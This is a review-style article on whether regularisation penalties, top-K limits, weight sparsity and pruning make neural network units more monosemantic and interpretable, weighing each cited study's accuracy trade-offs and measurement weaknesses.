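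*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a frozen CLIP model, removes the least useful features and adds named ones for missing concepts. It evaluates how interpretable the features are and how well they control generated text and images, so it provides no evidence about classification accuracy.

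### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

All these methods need a list of concepts, and no list contains everything a network might use. The diversity penalty doesn't reward a unit for detecting something useful that isn't on the list. A unit's position is always an average of listed words, so the penalty may even pull the unit towards the wrong word. If "crosswalk" were an anchor and "horizontal lines" were not on the list, the penalty could reward the AlexNet unit that Network Dissection mislabelled "crosswalk" for becoming worse at detecting lines and better at detecting crosswalks. Every anchor also has the same weight, even if it doesn't help the network recognise any scene.

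The classifier in a bottleneck model receives only the outputs of the concept units, so these models show what can happen when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time. The answer was yes if at least two were true. The first two concepts determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ it depends entirely on the third, so knowing only those two allows at most 75 per cent accuracy. A bottleneck model with units for only those two concepts scored over 90 per cent.

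It could do so because its units took continuous values. A unit for the first concept can output 0.8 or 0.9 for "true", and the difference can carry information about the third concept. Each of the two units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Researchers call this leakage. Raising the weight on the concept labels reduced leakage but significantly lowered accuracy, so the model could not have both pure units and high accuracy when the concept list was incomplete.

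Leaving a spare unit for the missing concept did not reliably help. Over repeated runs, the spare unit's AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4, so it captured the concept in only some runs. The task is small and artificial, but the result is a reason not to assume that the free units in a penalised or whitened layer will reliably capture any concept the list omits.

Leakage also means that good accuracy does not show that the concepts were well chosen. In the same paper, the researchers made up 100 meaningless concepts by dividing the space of digit images at random. A classifier given only a model's continuous predictions of these concepts distinguished odd from even digits with 92 per cent accuracy. A network that stays accurate after training with a concept penalty may therefore be using the concepts, or it may be using other information carried by the named units.

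*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against the prevailing view that leakage is purely harmful. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), extra information about the class can be useful when the concept list is incomplete, provided it is well controlled, but information about one concept in another concept's unit is always undesirable because the unit no longer represents only the concept it is named after. This suggests that a regulariser should keep the named units pure and put the remaining information in separate units. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes bottleneck models that do something similar with a side-channel, a separate path from the image to the class.

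A longer list of concepts omits fewer of them, but it is harder to match in full. Kulkarni's group found that a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features matched 96 per cent of Broden's concepts but only 28 per cent of 20,000 common English words. Many common words describe nothing visible, so the second figure makes the gap look larger than it is. On two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, which the autoencoder was trained on, it matched 73 and 55 per cent. A layer can therefore match almost all of Broden's concepts and still lack many that matter to its task.

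*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) presents a test for leakage that could also work for hidden units tied to concepts. It starts with the concepts least related to the class. One simple classifier predicts the class from the true labels of those concepts, and another predicts it from the model's values for them. If the second does much better, the values contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Running this test on the ResNet-18 trained with the diversity penalty would require images with both scene and concept labels, but would not require training a new network.

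## Can penalties that use no concept labels make units clearer?

A penalty that uses no concept labels avoids the work of labelling and cannot push a unit towards the wrong label. It instead encourages another property that clear units are supposed to have, such as being inactive on most inputs, being uncorrelated with other units, resembling neighbouring units, or responding consistently when the input changes slightly. Researchers have tested penalties based on each of these properties, but often without measuring both accuracy and the clarity of individual units. In the best-controlled test that measured both, the penalty did not make units clearer, and at full strength it lowered accuracy.

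### Penalising activity

An L1 penalty on activations adds up the size of every unit's activity in a layer:

R = Σ |zᵢ|

Here zᵢ is the activity of unit i, and training averages R over the inputs in a batch. A unit tends to stay inactive unless its activity lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty. The classic L1 penalty applies to weights rather than activities.

The dog and car units from the rotation example show why an L1 penalty might separate concepts. On a picture of a dog alone, the two original units have a total activity of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the two mixed units have activities of 0.71 and −0.71, whose absolute values add up to 1.41. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the original pair. A penalty on squared activity would be the same for both pairs, because the squares add up to 1 in each case.

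This preference reverses if the concepts usually occur together. When a picture contains both a dog and a car, the original units total 2, and the mixed units total only 1.41. If a fraction s of the pictures with either concept contain both, the average penalty is 1 + s for the original pair and 1.41 for the mixed pair. L1 thus favours the clear units only if s is below 0.41. Dogs and cars probably meet this condition, but beds and pillows might not. (The example allows negative activity, which a ReLU would remove.)

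A network can also lower the penalty without changing what any unit responds to. In a ReLU network, dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves every prediction the same, but cuts that unit's contribution to the penalty by 90 per cent. An L1 penalty on activations therefore also needs a limit on the weights, such as an L2 penalty.

Toy models give some reason to expect that less active units will be clearer. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found that the more monosemantic solutions had moderately negative biases, the constants added to each unit's input. A negative bias removes weak responses. If a unit responds strongly to dogs and weakly to cars, lowering the bias can remove the response to cars, but not if the unit responds equally to both. The study reached these solutions without raising the loss, but it did not use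 a penalty on activity to do so. There is also reason for caution, because an L1 penalty in Lecomte's toy networks aligned features with units but left some units responding to several features by chance.

Tong and colleagues compared L1 with their own graph penalty in classifiers trained on MNIST. Test accuracy over ten runs was 97.4 ± 0.4 per cent with L1 and 98.0 ± 0.3 per cent with the graph penalty, each at the strength that cross-validation selected. They did not score individual units, so the comparison does not show whether L1 made them clearer.

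### Penalising correlation

A decorrelation penalty pushes the correlation matrix C of a layer's units towards the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

R = ‖C − I‖² = Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs of different units

Penalising correlation between units could make them clearer by reducing duplication. Two copies of a dog detector have a correlation of 1, so the penalty pushes them to respond differently, and one of them may learn another concept instead. The penalty also discourages a layer from spreading one concept over many units whose activations rise and fall together.

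But uncorrelated units can each still mix two concepts. Suppose four kinds of picture are equally common, and compare a clear pair of units with a mixed pair:

| Picture | Dog unit | Car unit | Mixed unit 1 | Mixed unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Mixed unit 1 counts dogs and cars together, while mixed unit 2 goes up for cars and down for dogs. Both have a mean of 1, and on every picture at least one of them is at its mean, so their correlation is 0. The clear pair also has a correlation of 0, so the penalty is the same for both pairs and does not favour the clear one. A ReLU would not remove the problem, because no activity in the table is negative.

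### Decorrelation in language models

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added a decorrelation penalty when training language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The penalty had a weight of 0.0001 and applied to one block of the network.

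The performance measure was the share of outputs that GPT-3.5, another language model, judged to meet the criteria for a task. It is not classification accuracy. Each cell below gives the percentage for DPO alone, then for L1, then for decorrelation:

| Model | Toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 44.0 / 50.0 / 56.0 | 45.6 / 47.8 / 53.3 | 11.1 / 13.3 / 22.2 |
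| Llama 2 7B, chat | 30.0 / 28.0 / 43.0 | 69.5 / 62.8 / 75.8 | 68.0 / 67.0 / 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 56.0 / 58.0 / 57.0 | 78.3 / 83.6 / 84.2 | 13.3 / 11.1 / 17.8 |

Decorrelation beat plain DPO in all nine comparisons, while L1 did so in five. Some of the tests may have been small. Every sycophancy score for Llama 3 is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests that the test had about 45 prompts and that the rise from 13.3 to 17.8 per cent was a difference of two answers. The results also depended heavily on which block had the penalty, so a fair comparison requires choosing the block on separate data. The best blocks were in the middle of the network for toxicity and near the start for reframing.

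The evidence about units is much weaker, because Yan and colleagues measured a proxy for monosemanticity. For the Llama models, they computed one minus the cosine similarity between the activity patterns that different input texts produced, which is high when the patterns are very different. DPO raised the proxy and the penalty kept it higher late in training, but because the proxy compares inputs rather than units, neither result shows that any unit came to respond to a single concept.

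Their justification for the proxy comes from the toy model of Elhage's group, where WᵀW is diagonal if all the features have perpendicular directions. Monosemantic units make WᵀW diagonal, but it can also be diagonal when units are not monosemantic. Rotating the layer by Q replaces W with QW, and (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW, so the matrix stays diagonal even if every unit now mixes several features.

Yan's group also looked at the words most closely linked to the strongest units in each layer. In a model trained with the penalty on toxicity data, the last layer's words shared a clear theme, with examples such as "killed", "attacked" and "injured", while the first layer's were mostly word fragments. The published list does not include a model trained without the penalty, so the theme may have come from the data or from the layer's position next to the output.

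The penalty may have helped by reducing overfitting, which does not require clear units. If one answer in a pair is always preferred, DPO keeps pushing the two answers' scores further apart, and with little data the model can learn shortcuts for separating them. Yan and colleagues argue that decorrelation counters this overfitting by encouraging the model to use more varied features. Those features could each be spread over many units and still reduce overfitting.

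### Should training encourage or inhibit monosemantic units?

Yan and colleagues were responding to a claim that monosemantic units reduce networks' performance. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform better partly because they have fewer such units. As evidence, they switched off a French-specific unit in language models of several sizes and found that the loss on French text rose less in the larger models.

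They then tried to reduce monosemanticity directly. Their measure compares a unit's activity z on one input with its mean z̄ and variance S² over earlier inputs:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

φ measures how unusual a unit's activity is, not whether the unit responds to a single concept. A unit with activity 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest has φ = (1 − p)/p whenever it is active. If it is active on 1 per cent of inputs, φ is 99, whether those inputs are all dogs or half dogs and half bridges. A perfect sky detector that is active on half of all images has a φ of only 1.

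In each batch, the method finds the unit with the highest φ and replaces its activity with its mean, so that later layers have to use other units. On its own, this replacement can make the unit more active. Suppose a cat unit has a mean of 1 and an activity of 7 on a picture of a cat. Later layers receive 1, and a training step may push that value towards 7, which raises the unit's real activity to 8. Wang and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of the gradient, so that the same step lowers the activity to 6. They remove the mechanism at test time.

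The performance gains were small. The method raised the average score of BERT, an early language model, from 79.6 to 80.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Tuning the method's settings brought the score to 80.5. On ImageNet, three sizes of the image classifier Swin gained 0.2, 0.2 and 0.0 points without tuning, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 points with it. Wang and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant.

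The researchers' controls make it doubtful that less monosemanticity caused the gains on ImageNet. The version without the reversed gradient slightly increased φ, as they had predicted, yet its accuracy gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0 points were almost as large as those of the untuned method. Replacing a unit's activity during training resembles dropout aimed at unusually active units, and could regularise the network whether or not the units become more mixed. On GLUE, the reversed gradient made more difference, with a score of 80.2 compared with 79.8 without it.

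Yan's group challenged the claim about model size. They measured monosemanticity using each unit's weights and bias. GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters scored higher than one with 355 million, but a related model with 2.7 billion scored lower than all three. The group concluded that size had no consistent relationship with monosemanticity, and that comparing different models was unreliable because their training also differs. Within GPT-2 models, DPO raised the score in earlier layers, but the score fell in later ones.

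Wang's group replied in *Learning Towards Emergence* with a test of φ. They used labelled text to find the ten most monosemantic units in each of several Pythia language models. These units had a much higher φ on their own feature than on other text, and a higher φ than randomly chosen units had on their best feature. φ also fell as the models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The test shows that φ detects clear units when they respond to their feature, but not that it can distinguish them from units that respond to two rare features, which a penalty would need it to do.

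The same paper extends the method to pretraining and reports that a penalty-style version was effective in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. It also introduces a "False Killing Rate", the share of suppressed activations that occurred on inputs without the unit's main feature. The rate matters because suppressing more units increases the risk of suppressing polysemantic ones, which the method is meant to preserve.

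The two groups' performance results are compatible because they come from different models, tasks and measures. Wang's group originally fine-tuned fairly small networks for language and image tasks and trained a rainfall forecaster. Yan's group used language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and judged their answers to prompts. One network could even satisfy both groups' criteria. Suppose each input produces a random pattern of +1 and −1 over 4,000 units. Every unit then responds positively to about half of all inputs, so φ is about 1 and no unit counts as monosemantic by Wang's measure. But the patterns for any two inputs have a cosine similarity near 0, so Yan's proxy is high.

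*Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (November 2025), says that whether to inhibit or encourage monosemanticity "remains unsettled". *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) supports encouraging it, and reports that monosemantic features were much more robust than polysemantic ones, for example when the training data were noisy. But robustness to noise is a different goal from accuracy on ordinary images, so this result does not settle the question for classifiers. A direct test would have to raise and lower the monosemanticity of one network, as Leavitt and Morcos did for class selectivity, and count its interpretable units with a measure not used in training.

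### Making neighbouring units alike

Spatial penalties give each unit a position and push neighbours towards similar behaviour, loosely imitating the maps found in the brain. Tong's graph spectral regularisation does this with the units' activity:

R = Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

The weight wᵢⱼ is positive if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. On MNIST, Tong and colleagues arranged 64 units in an 8 × 8 grid, and each digit came to activate its own region. When the network mistook a 9 for a 7, the region for 7 was active too. These regions make the layer easier to read as a whole, but the penalty does not require each unit within a region to have a distinct meaning, and it is lowest when neighbours are identical.

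Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested a related penalty and did score single units. They trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to exchange information between them. Their penalty compares weights instead of activity:

loss = cross-entropy + α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

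Here wᵢ is the list of incoming weights of unit i, α is the penalty weight, and the sum covers neighbouring units on a fixed grid. The penalty acted on the output of the attention step in all 12 blocks. The networks classified images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the researchers trained three networks for each value of α.

They based the monosemanticity score on the entropy H of a unit's activity over the classes:

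M = (ln 100 − H) / ln 100

M is 1 if a unit is active for one class and 0 if it is equally active for all of them.

| α | Accuracy | Monosemanticity | Effect of a class's top units, relative to random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2 ± 0.5% | 0.234 ± 0.002 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 61.4 ± 0.2% | 0.235 ± 0.003 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 59.6 ± 0.5% | 0.236 ± 0.002 | 2.79 |

The weak penalty raised classification performance by 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs, while the strong penalty lowered it by 1.6 points. Monosemanticity did not change significantly, and all three scores correspond to activity spread evenly over about 34 classes. The runs varied so little that a rise of 0.005 would probably have been detectable, and even a rise of that size would reduce the number of classes by less than one. The share of units scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26 to 0.78 per cent, but in a layer of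 384 units that is from one unit to three.

Ranka and colleagues emphasise the result in the last column. For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 most active units and copied their activity from an image of that class into the network's processing of another image. They measured how much this changed the network's output and divided the change by the effect of copying 16 random units. The ratio rose with the penalty, so the most active units for a class had more influence as a group.

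The researchers describe these groups as spatial clusters, but chose them by activity, not position. Under the strong penalty, the average distance between the 16 units was only 6 per cent shorter than without it. The statistical support also depends on what counts as an observation. Treating each combination of class and network as a separate observation gives p < 0.0001, but comparing the three networks at each strength gives p = 0.08.

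The null result also does not rule out every improvement in the units. Like class selectivity, the score would miss clear detectors of parts or textures that many classes share. Ranka's group suggest repeating the test with an image-similarity score that does not depend on classes, like the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The choice of layer may also matter. The output of the attention step has no activation function of its own, and earlier rotation tests found few interpretable units in such layers. The same penalty might have a different effect on units that pass through a ReLU.

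### Penalising sensitivity to small changes

A unit that reacts strongly to invisible changes in an image is unlikely to be tracking something a person would name. That is a reason to penalise sensitivity, as *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* does. The method adds five random perturbations of size ε to each image and records how much each unit's activity changes. Apart from constants that do not affect training, the published steps simplify to

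R = Σ (average change in activity per unit) / ε, summed over layers

The paper divides each unit's change by the unit's mean activity and later multiplies by that mean, so the two steps cancel. As with L1, a network can therefore lower the penalty in its hidden layers by shrinking their activity and enlarging later weights.

The researchers compared this penalty with two others meant to resist adversarial images. Jacobian regularisation penalises the squared derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input pixels. Adversarial training replaces the training images with adversarial versions of them. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

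| Training | Accuracy, ten-layer ResNet | Accuracy, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 90.0% | 93.1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| Adversarial training | 79.2% | 94.1% |

All three lowered accuracy but, according to the paper, improved interpretability. The paper measures interpretability by the quality of attribution maps, which score each pixel by its effect on the predicted class. It checks whether a map stays stable when the image changes slightly, whether removing the highlighted pixels affects the prediction, and whether the map concentrates on few pixels. A network can do well on all three checks even if none of its units matches a concept.

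The stability scores are also partly circular, because the maps are based on gradients and the penalties reduce the network's response to small changes. The faithfulness check, which removes pixels, is less circular. For the ResNet, one faithfulness score rose from −0.22 to 0.46 under the sensitivity penalty. For VGG19 it rose only from −0.18 to −0.08, so removing the pixels ranked as important still did not have the expected effect.

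Unusually, the researchers also published a range of penalty weights, after ten epochs of training the ResNet at each:

| λ | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 93% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.26 |
| 200 | 90% | 0.38 |
| 500 | 86% | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 78% | 0.45 |

Most of the improvement in faithfulness came early. Going from 60 to 200 raised faithfulness by 0.23 and lowered accuracy by 3 points, while going from 200 to 1,000 raised faithfulness by 0.07 and lowered accuracy by another 12 points. A similar table for interpretable units would show whether they follow the same kind of curve.

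### What adversarial training does to units

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, keeping the rest of the set-up the same, and used CLIP-Dissect to label the units in the last group of convolutions. Adversarial training cut accuracy on clean images from 94.29 to 83.42 per cent but raised accuracy on adversarial images from nearly 0 to 50 per cent.

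The adversarially trained network had 30 interpretable units for colours, compared with 2 in the standard network, but fewer for objects, scenes and parts. Detectors for the dataset's own classes mostly disappeared, falling from 15 to 1 for dogs, from 11 to 3 for cars and from 10 to 3 for cats. The researchers report the same pattern in several trained models.

They suggest that objects and parts depend on fine detail, which adversarial changes easily disrupt, while broad colours survive. If so, the loss of object detectors could explain part of the fall in accuracy. This loss is harder to reconcile with earlier work, cited in the sensitivity paper, which found that adversarially trained networks rely more on overall shape and less on texture. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which may make colour unusually useful. Khan's group labelled the units using Broden's much larger photographs.

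A colour unit is as easy to name as a dog unit, so the shift does not necessarily make the layer less interpretable. The standard network's 15 dog units also cover only one concept if they are all labelled "dog". But someone trying to work out why the network mistook a cat for a dog would probably learn more from a unit for ears or snouts than from a colour unit. An attribution map could still become cleaner, because it shows which pixels mattered, not what the units detected in them.

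## Does building sparsity into the network work better than a penalty?

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* applies an L1 penalty on activity to the last hidden layer of an image classifier. A network trained with such a penalty can still trade sparsity for accuracy by keeping many units active. A "top-K" limit rules out that trade by keeping only the layer's K largest activities for each input and setting the rest to zero. With K = 2, the values (5, 3, 2, 0.5) become (5, 3, 0, 0), even if a third active unit would have made the network more accurate.

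A network can lower an L1 penalty by shrinking its activity and enlarging later weights. The limit also prevents this workaround, because if all four values in the example shrink tenfold, the same two units are still the largest.

There is some reason to expect clearer units from a hard limit that lets only K units be active at once. With superposition, the next layer identifies a feature by comparing several units that each carry part of it. When few units can be active, there is less to compare, so it helps to give each feature its own unit, and a wide layer has room for that. But the limit doesn't restrict what each unit responds to. A unit that detects both dogs and bridges takes one of the K places on either picture, so the limit alone does not rule it out.

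Most of the evidence on built-in sparsity comes from language models, where performance means prediction loss. In image classifiers, researchers have mostly tested pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, and it has done little or nothing to make individual units more interpretable.

### An activation function that favours a few units

An early attempt changed the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity in a language model's fully connected layers with

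SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. Multiplying each value by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The values (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly change, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrink to a quarter of their size. A feature held by one unit therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over many units loses most of it. This activation function does not fix the number of active units, so it is a softer constraint than top-K.

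On its own, the new function made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. With an extra layer normalisation after it, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5 per cent of their size.

Some of the researchers then judged 60 units from each of ten models, without knowing which model a unit came from. They spent a minute or two on the passages that activated each unit strongly, and called the unit interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, which could easily be chance with 60 units per model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the two designs,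 so the normalisation seems to have produced part of the gain.

The normalisation also makes the result harder to trust, because it can restore activity that the activation function suppressed. For example, it turns both (4, 4, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature spread over many units can therefore pass through the activation function as weak activity and regain its full strength before the next layer. The raters saw each unit's activity before the normalisation and judged only the strongest activations, so they could have missed such features.

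Elhage and colleagues warned that superposition may be "smuggled through" in this way, making some features easier to read and others harder, but they still considered the change worthwhile. In a note added after publication, they were more pessimistic about their measure, because a unit that responds to one concept when strongly active may respond to others when weakly active. They thought this was a particular risk when a design aims to make strong activations clear.

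### Keeping only the top few units

*Sparse Transformer* uses a top-K limit. Its main model is a language model with five layers, each with 8,192 units in its fully connected part, of which at most eight are active for any token. The researchers trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, and compared it with three models without the limit, using the automated interpretation score:

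| Model | Units per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Matching the models on loss matters because a model that predicts poorly may have learned only simple patterns, and units that detect simple patterns are easy to describe. The dense model with 1,024 units predicts the stories about as well as the sparse one, so the difference in their scores is not due to performance.

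These two models also differ in width, which can make units clearer on its own, so the dense model of equal width serves as a control. Widening the layer from 256 to 8,192 units without the limit raised the score by about 0.10, and adding the limit at that width raised it by another 0.20. The sparse model's 95 per cent interval, 0.82 to 0.91, is well above those of all three dense models.

The clearer units came at a price in width, since the sparse model needed eight times as many units as the dense one to reach the same loss. From 35 models with different widths and limits, the researchers fitted the formula

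loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of units per layer divided by 256. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. The extra units still cost computation, because the layer has to calculate all 8,192 values before it can select the largest eight. Very wide layers also waste units. With 16,384 units and K = 8, 22.9 per cent were dead, compared with 3.5 per cent in the main model.

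In the same study, the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had 8,192 units. A typical sparse unit corresponded mainly to about 20 dense units, and a typical dense unit drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense unit combined four unrelated sparse units, including one that helps to predict body parts and one that helps to predict expressions of time. This is unusually direct evidence for the capacity argument because the narrower layer approximated the same computation and its units became mixed.

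It is less clear how far the result extends. All 35 models used the same random seed, and the scores cover 100 units per model. The concepts in children's stories are also simple. Of the 20 units the researchers inspected by hand, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. In a model that handles abstract reasoning, concepts may not match individual units so neatly.

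### Limiting the number of weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections instead. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also mildly limited activity, with one value in four nonzero, so the weight limit may not account for all of the effect.

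They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as which kind of quotation mark closes a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes that can do the task when every other node is fixed at its average activity. A node is a single unit or channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. At a similar prediction loss, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense one.

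The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One node detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first signal to locate the mark and the second to copy its type. A person can follow the whole computation, which is rarely possible in a dense model.

A small circuit can still contain units that are hard to interpret, because it describes what its nodes do in one task, and the same nodes may do something else in other text. For example, a node that detects quotation marks in this task might also respond to dates elsewhere. The node would be polysemantic, but the circuit would still have nine edges. Gao and colleagues checked their nodes on the full range of training text and found that some, but not all, were monosemantic. Conversely, a task might need a large circuit with hundreds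 of units that each have one clear meaning.

In a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but a higher prediction loss. Increasing the width while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. The wider model has more possible places for its connections, and each unit has fewer of them. As in the model with eight active units, the extra width made up for performance lost in making the network easier to interpret.

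Sparse models are "extremely inefficient" to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Training keeps gradients for every weight, including those set to zero, so allowing only one weight in 1,000 to be nonzero does not cut the computation 1,000-fold. The researchers also found it difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a possible workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned mappings between the two, but they describe the results as preliminary.

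### Can people read single weights?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the remaining weights have a clear role across all kinds of text, not just in one task. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

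To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. The rule passed if keeping the weight there recovered at least 75 per cent of the loss increase caused by removing it everywhere, and if keeping it only in the rest of the text recovered no more than 25 per cent. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raised the loss by 0.004, keeping it where the rule applied had to leave the loss no more than 0.001 above normal. A rule could apply to at most half of the text, so a rule that applied everywhere could not pass.

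| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, a dense model of general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, so they do not count a sparse model's missing weights in its favour. The two models trained on short stories give the best comparison because they share an architecture, while the other two differ in training text as well as sparsity. Testing on new text showed that most of the rules for dense models described chance features of the original passages.

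Even in the clearest model, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights did not pass reliably. A readable weight can also belong to an unreadable unit. For example, a unit that responds to both dogs and cars is polysemantic, but one of its incoming weights might matter only for dogs and have a simple rule.

### Pruning image classifiers

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether removing surplus weights makes units easier to interpret, using 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet. They repeatedly removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After eight rounds, 16.8 per cent of the weights remained, and accuracy was as high as before.

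Pruning neither noticeably improved nor damaged the units' interpretability, as measured by Network Dissection. In all three training runs, the number of detectors and the number of different concepts among 2,048 units in the last group of layers barely changed until accuracy began to fall. With only 11 per cent of the weights left, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those matched the same concept as before.

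Later results broadly agree. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned and retrained GoogLeNet. Their best version had 60 per cent of its parameters removed and reached 72.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.1 per cent for an unpruned network trained for 50 extra epochs. That difference is too small to establish a gain. The pruning rate was not significantly correlated with unit interpretability (correlation 0.092).

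However, their interpretability score has a serious weakness, because some networks with an accuracy of only 0.1 per cent scored highly. The score depends on how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another, so a network that sorts images by colour could score highly and still recognise almost nothing.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, identifies a further problem with studies of pruning. Pruned networks usually receive extra training to recover their accuracy, and the extra training can itself change the units. Zhang therefore compared pruned vision transformers with a dense one that had the same extra training. The unit score is the chance that a unit's activity correctly ranks an image of the class above another image, or the reverse for units that suppress the class. It covers the 50 most important units for each class in the last block:

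| Network | Unit score | Size of a class circuit, share of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense network | 0.853 | 15.0% |
| Dense network with extra training | 0.773 | About 0.2 points larger than the original |
| 70% of weights removed, then extra training | 0.791 | 15.8% |
| 90% of weights removed, then extra training | 0.774 | 15.8% |

The extra training made the units less class-specific, and pruning 70 per cent of the weights recovered a small part of that loss. Without the control, pruning would have appeared to cause the fall. In a second vision transformer, pruning lowered the score, so the benefit is not consistent. Like the class selectivity index, the score measures class specificity, not clarity.

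Accuracy fell from 83.7 to 81.6 per cent with extra training alone. The network with 90 per cent of its weights removed reached only 61.5 per cent, and its units were no clearer and its circuits no smaller.

The circuits also show why it matters how sparsity is counted. With 70 and 90 per cent of the network's weights removed, they had about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense network's circuits, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. They contained slightly more nodes, and a circuit with 15 per cent of the network's 74,160 nodes has over 11,000, far too many for a person to follow. Gao and colleagues' main measure counts edges, so some of their 16-fold reduction could also come from having fewer weights between the same nodes. Reporting the number of nodes at matched loss would show how much.

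Zhang suggests that sparse training can shape a network's computation from the start, while pruning removes weights after that computation has formed. Frankle and Bau's result is some evidence against this explanation, because their networks relearned almost everything with most weights fixed at zero and still gained no detectors. But at comparable accuracy their networks kept at least a tenth of the weights, rather than a thousandth, and the layers were no wider. They also used a dense network to choose which weights to keep. An image classifier trained from scratch with a much stricter limit and much wider layers could still give a different result.

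### Image classifiers with built-in sparsity

*DISCOVER* (2023) builds image classifiers in which units compete within groups. Larger groups leave fewer units active on each image. One of the networks is an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365, the combination *CLIP-Dissect* used, which makes this one of the closest counterparts to the 2018 experiments. The paper reports that one of its networks lost only 1 per cent in accuracy, with training settings that were not tuned for the new design, and that competition can even raise accuracy under the same set-up. The researchers mainly wanted to make units easier to identify by dissection rather than to maximise accuracy, so the accuracy figures probably understate what the design can do.

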